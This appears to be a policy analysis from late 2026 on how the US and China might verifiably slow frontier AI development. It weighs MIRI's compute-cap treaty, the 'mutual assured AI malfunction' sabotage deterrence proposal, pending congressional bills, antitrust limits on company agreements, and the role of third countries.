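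Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well under a hundredth the size of the largest runs in 2025. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations, because post-training can make an old model much more capable. Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, would continue under supervision. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored data center. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need nearly five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so clusters below the threshold would be fairly harmless, at least with today's methods.

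The limits on research are more radical. Governments would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training a model more efficiently or across many scattered computers. Without this ban, the compute limit would stop being effective within a few years. But much of this work is ideas, mathematics and small experiments. An American law against publishing it would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. A ban would also cover research whose dangers nobody could know in advance.

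MIRI's plan assumes that some governments will cheat or stay out. Members could respond to a suspected violation with inspections and sanctions, and in an extreme case with sabotage or military force. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterward. This closes a gap in ordinary arms treaties, which a country can leave as soon as it is ready to build the banned weapons. But members would also give up the right to leave and then race, which both Washington and Beijing would find very hard to accept.

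Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan was technically sufficient, but acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist. A halt at this level would do more to prevent superintelligence than any of the other plans, and would treat the two countries more equally than a speed limit. It would also demand the most of investors, researchers and governments, who would all have to give up gains that many still expect to be safe.

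### Threats instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without signing anything. If one country came close to dominating the others with AI, the others would sabotage its project. Knowing this should deter every government from trying. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

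The threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those fail, a government could openly attack a data center's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep such attacks from starting a general war, they want governments to make the sequence clear in advance, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, both have business interests in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

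The proposal needs neither trust nor a vote in Congress, but it depends on a government being willing to attack. Suppose that foreign dominance would mean a loss of 100 for a country, and that an attack has a 10% chance of starting a war that would mean a loss of 500. The expected loss from attacking is then 50. If the attack is sure to succeed, it is worthwhile only when the project has more than a 50% chance of bringing dominance. If the attack works only half the time, it is never worthwhile, because even if dominance were certain, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 50.

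A government would therefore need both strong evidence and a reliable means of attack, and it may not get the evidence until the project is nearly finished. Most of the damage might not last, because a company can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy and a bomb does not destroy the researchers' knowledge. The threat of attack also gives each country a reason to hide and disperse its chips, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

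RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence is meant to stop a country from using weapons it already has, while sabotage has to stop a country from building something. Sabotage is closer to a preventive strike, and attackers have often disagreed with their targets about what the target was building. An American company might think it was training a better model for customers while Chinese intelligence officers thought the company was about to disarm China.

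Sabotage and treaties overlap, since MIRI's plan for a treaty also relies on force as a last resort. A treaty would add an agreed limit, inspectors who could say whether someone had exceeded it, and a chance to explain before an attack. Without these, each government would have to guess whether a rival had gone too far. The threat of sabotage may discourage an open bid for dominance, but it offers little protection against a company losing control of a model during gradual progress, because no rival would see a moment to attack.

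### Fear, fair terms and quick detection

By December 2026 the two governments shared a fear of hackers and terrorists. Xi had also warned about loss of control, but the governments did not yet share a fear of AI itself that was strong enough to make them slow down. Some Americans hope that public opinion will move Trump. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But people who want slower progress because of jobs or electricity bills may still oppose a deal that helps China.

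Smith argues that AI safety advocates must frighten two groups they have neglected, American skeptics and China. He is right that fear on one side is not enough for a mutual slowdown, but if China mainly fears American models, it may only want stronger models of its own.

The terms are even less settled, because neither government has proposed a limit. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Washington tightened chip controls in November and that Amodei, the best-known American advocate of a slower pace, supports three more bills on chips. In Mowshowitz's account, Amodei argues in his essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That may persuade American politicians to accept domestic regulation, but Beijing can infer from the same argument that American restraint would come with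 more pressure on China.

Detection is currently good enough only for a crude agreement, such as a ban on very large new data centers, or for short, reversible steps that need less certainty. A multi-year cap on training would require better detection equipment.

### Who could order the companies to slow down?

The White House cannot easily promise a pace of AI development that American companies are not required to keep. It has shown that it can restrict finished models, as in June 2026, when its restrictions kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh. But a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so controlling releases does not control the pace of research.

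*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but laboratories could still race to develop models internally.

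Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and put government evaluators inside the companies. An American president could use these powers to carry out a deal with China, but most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028, about two years after Amodei warned of disaster within 6 to 12 months. Congress will also have to start again soon, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

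Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like a cartel's agreement to limit output. On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

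The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed with one another, since each company is free to slow down on its own. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their objection is reasonable, because an exemption for "safety" could also protect an agreement to keep out smaller rivals. A law that set the pace would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of bargaining with each other.

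A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could drop it, so Chinese negotiators would presumably offer less in return.

China's leaders face far fewer legal obstacles than US leaders do, as their restrictions on buying H200 chips showed. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public two days before what would have been the largest share offering in history. No Chinese AI developer could expect to win a public fight with the Communist Party over an order to stop training a model.

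The provinces are less certain to obey, as the glut of local data centers suggests. The party could also secretly exempt a military project from a limit it imposed on everyone else. American negotiators would therefore worry more about whether Beijing would tell the truth about its companies than about whether it could control them.

### Everyone else with chips

Third countries would matter more under a low limit on training compute than under a high one. Few countries could assemble enough chips for a training run larger than those of 2025, so a limit at that level might need the cooperation of a few dozen governments at most. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to cover clusters of 100 good chips, which nearly any country could obtain.

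If they acted together, Washington and Beijing could put heavy pressure on other countries by refusing to supply chips to any that would not accept inspectors. But much chip production depends on Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognize. An agreement that relied on records from Taiwan's chip factories would need a way to include the factories without treating Taiwan as a state.

Other governments may also object to rules that two leaders wrote for everybody. Countries that join China's new AI organization mostly want more access to the technology, and they might see a halt as shutting them out after rich countries had already gotten it. Guaranteeing them access to existing AI services could help, and MIRI's plan would allow this because it preserves current uses. So far, neither Washington nor Beijing has offered third countries anything tied to a slowdown.

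### What could change the answer?

An accident worse than the Hugging Face break-in might change both governments' minds. The break-in helped persuade the heads of American companies to call for restraint, but it hurt nobody and did not persuade either president. An accident would have more effect if it harmed both countries, if experts in both agreed on the cause, and if more careful development would clearly have prevented it. The scenario in josefely's essay begins after a warning of this kind, and governments then combine several verification methods to slow down.

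An accident could also speed up the race. If an American model shut down part of China's power grid, Beijing might believe that Washington had ordered an attack. If terrorists used a Chinese open-weight model, Congress might respond with sanctions and more money for American AI. The incident channel could influence whether the race slowed down or sped up, because an early warning and a shared investigation would make an accident easier to recognize as one.

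Progress inside the laboratories could matter as much as an accident. If officials in both countries saw AI carrying out most AI research without people understanding the results, they might become more cautious, or they might conclude that their own country had only a few months to win. They are more likely to race if they learn of the breakthrough through spies, and more likely to be cautious if their own experts have reproduced the danger and compared results with the other side.

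The balance of power will also change. If Chinese models caught up, Washington would have less of a lead to lose by accepting a limit, and if they fell further behind, Beijing might accept one in return for chips. Either change could also strengthen politicians who would rather win the race than negotiate. A crisis over Taiwan could end the talks.

A mutual slowdown could start with an American law. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin expects the companies' competing incentives to hinder a slowdown. The law could change those incentives by making every American company follow the same waiting period, with outside evaluators checking compliance. China could then see whether the rule delayed American models, and American negotiators could offer to lengthen the wait if Chinese companies adopted one too.
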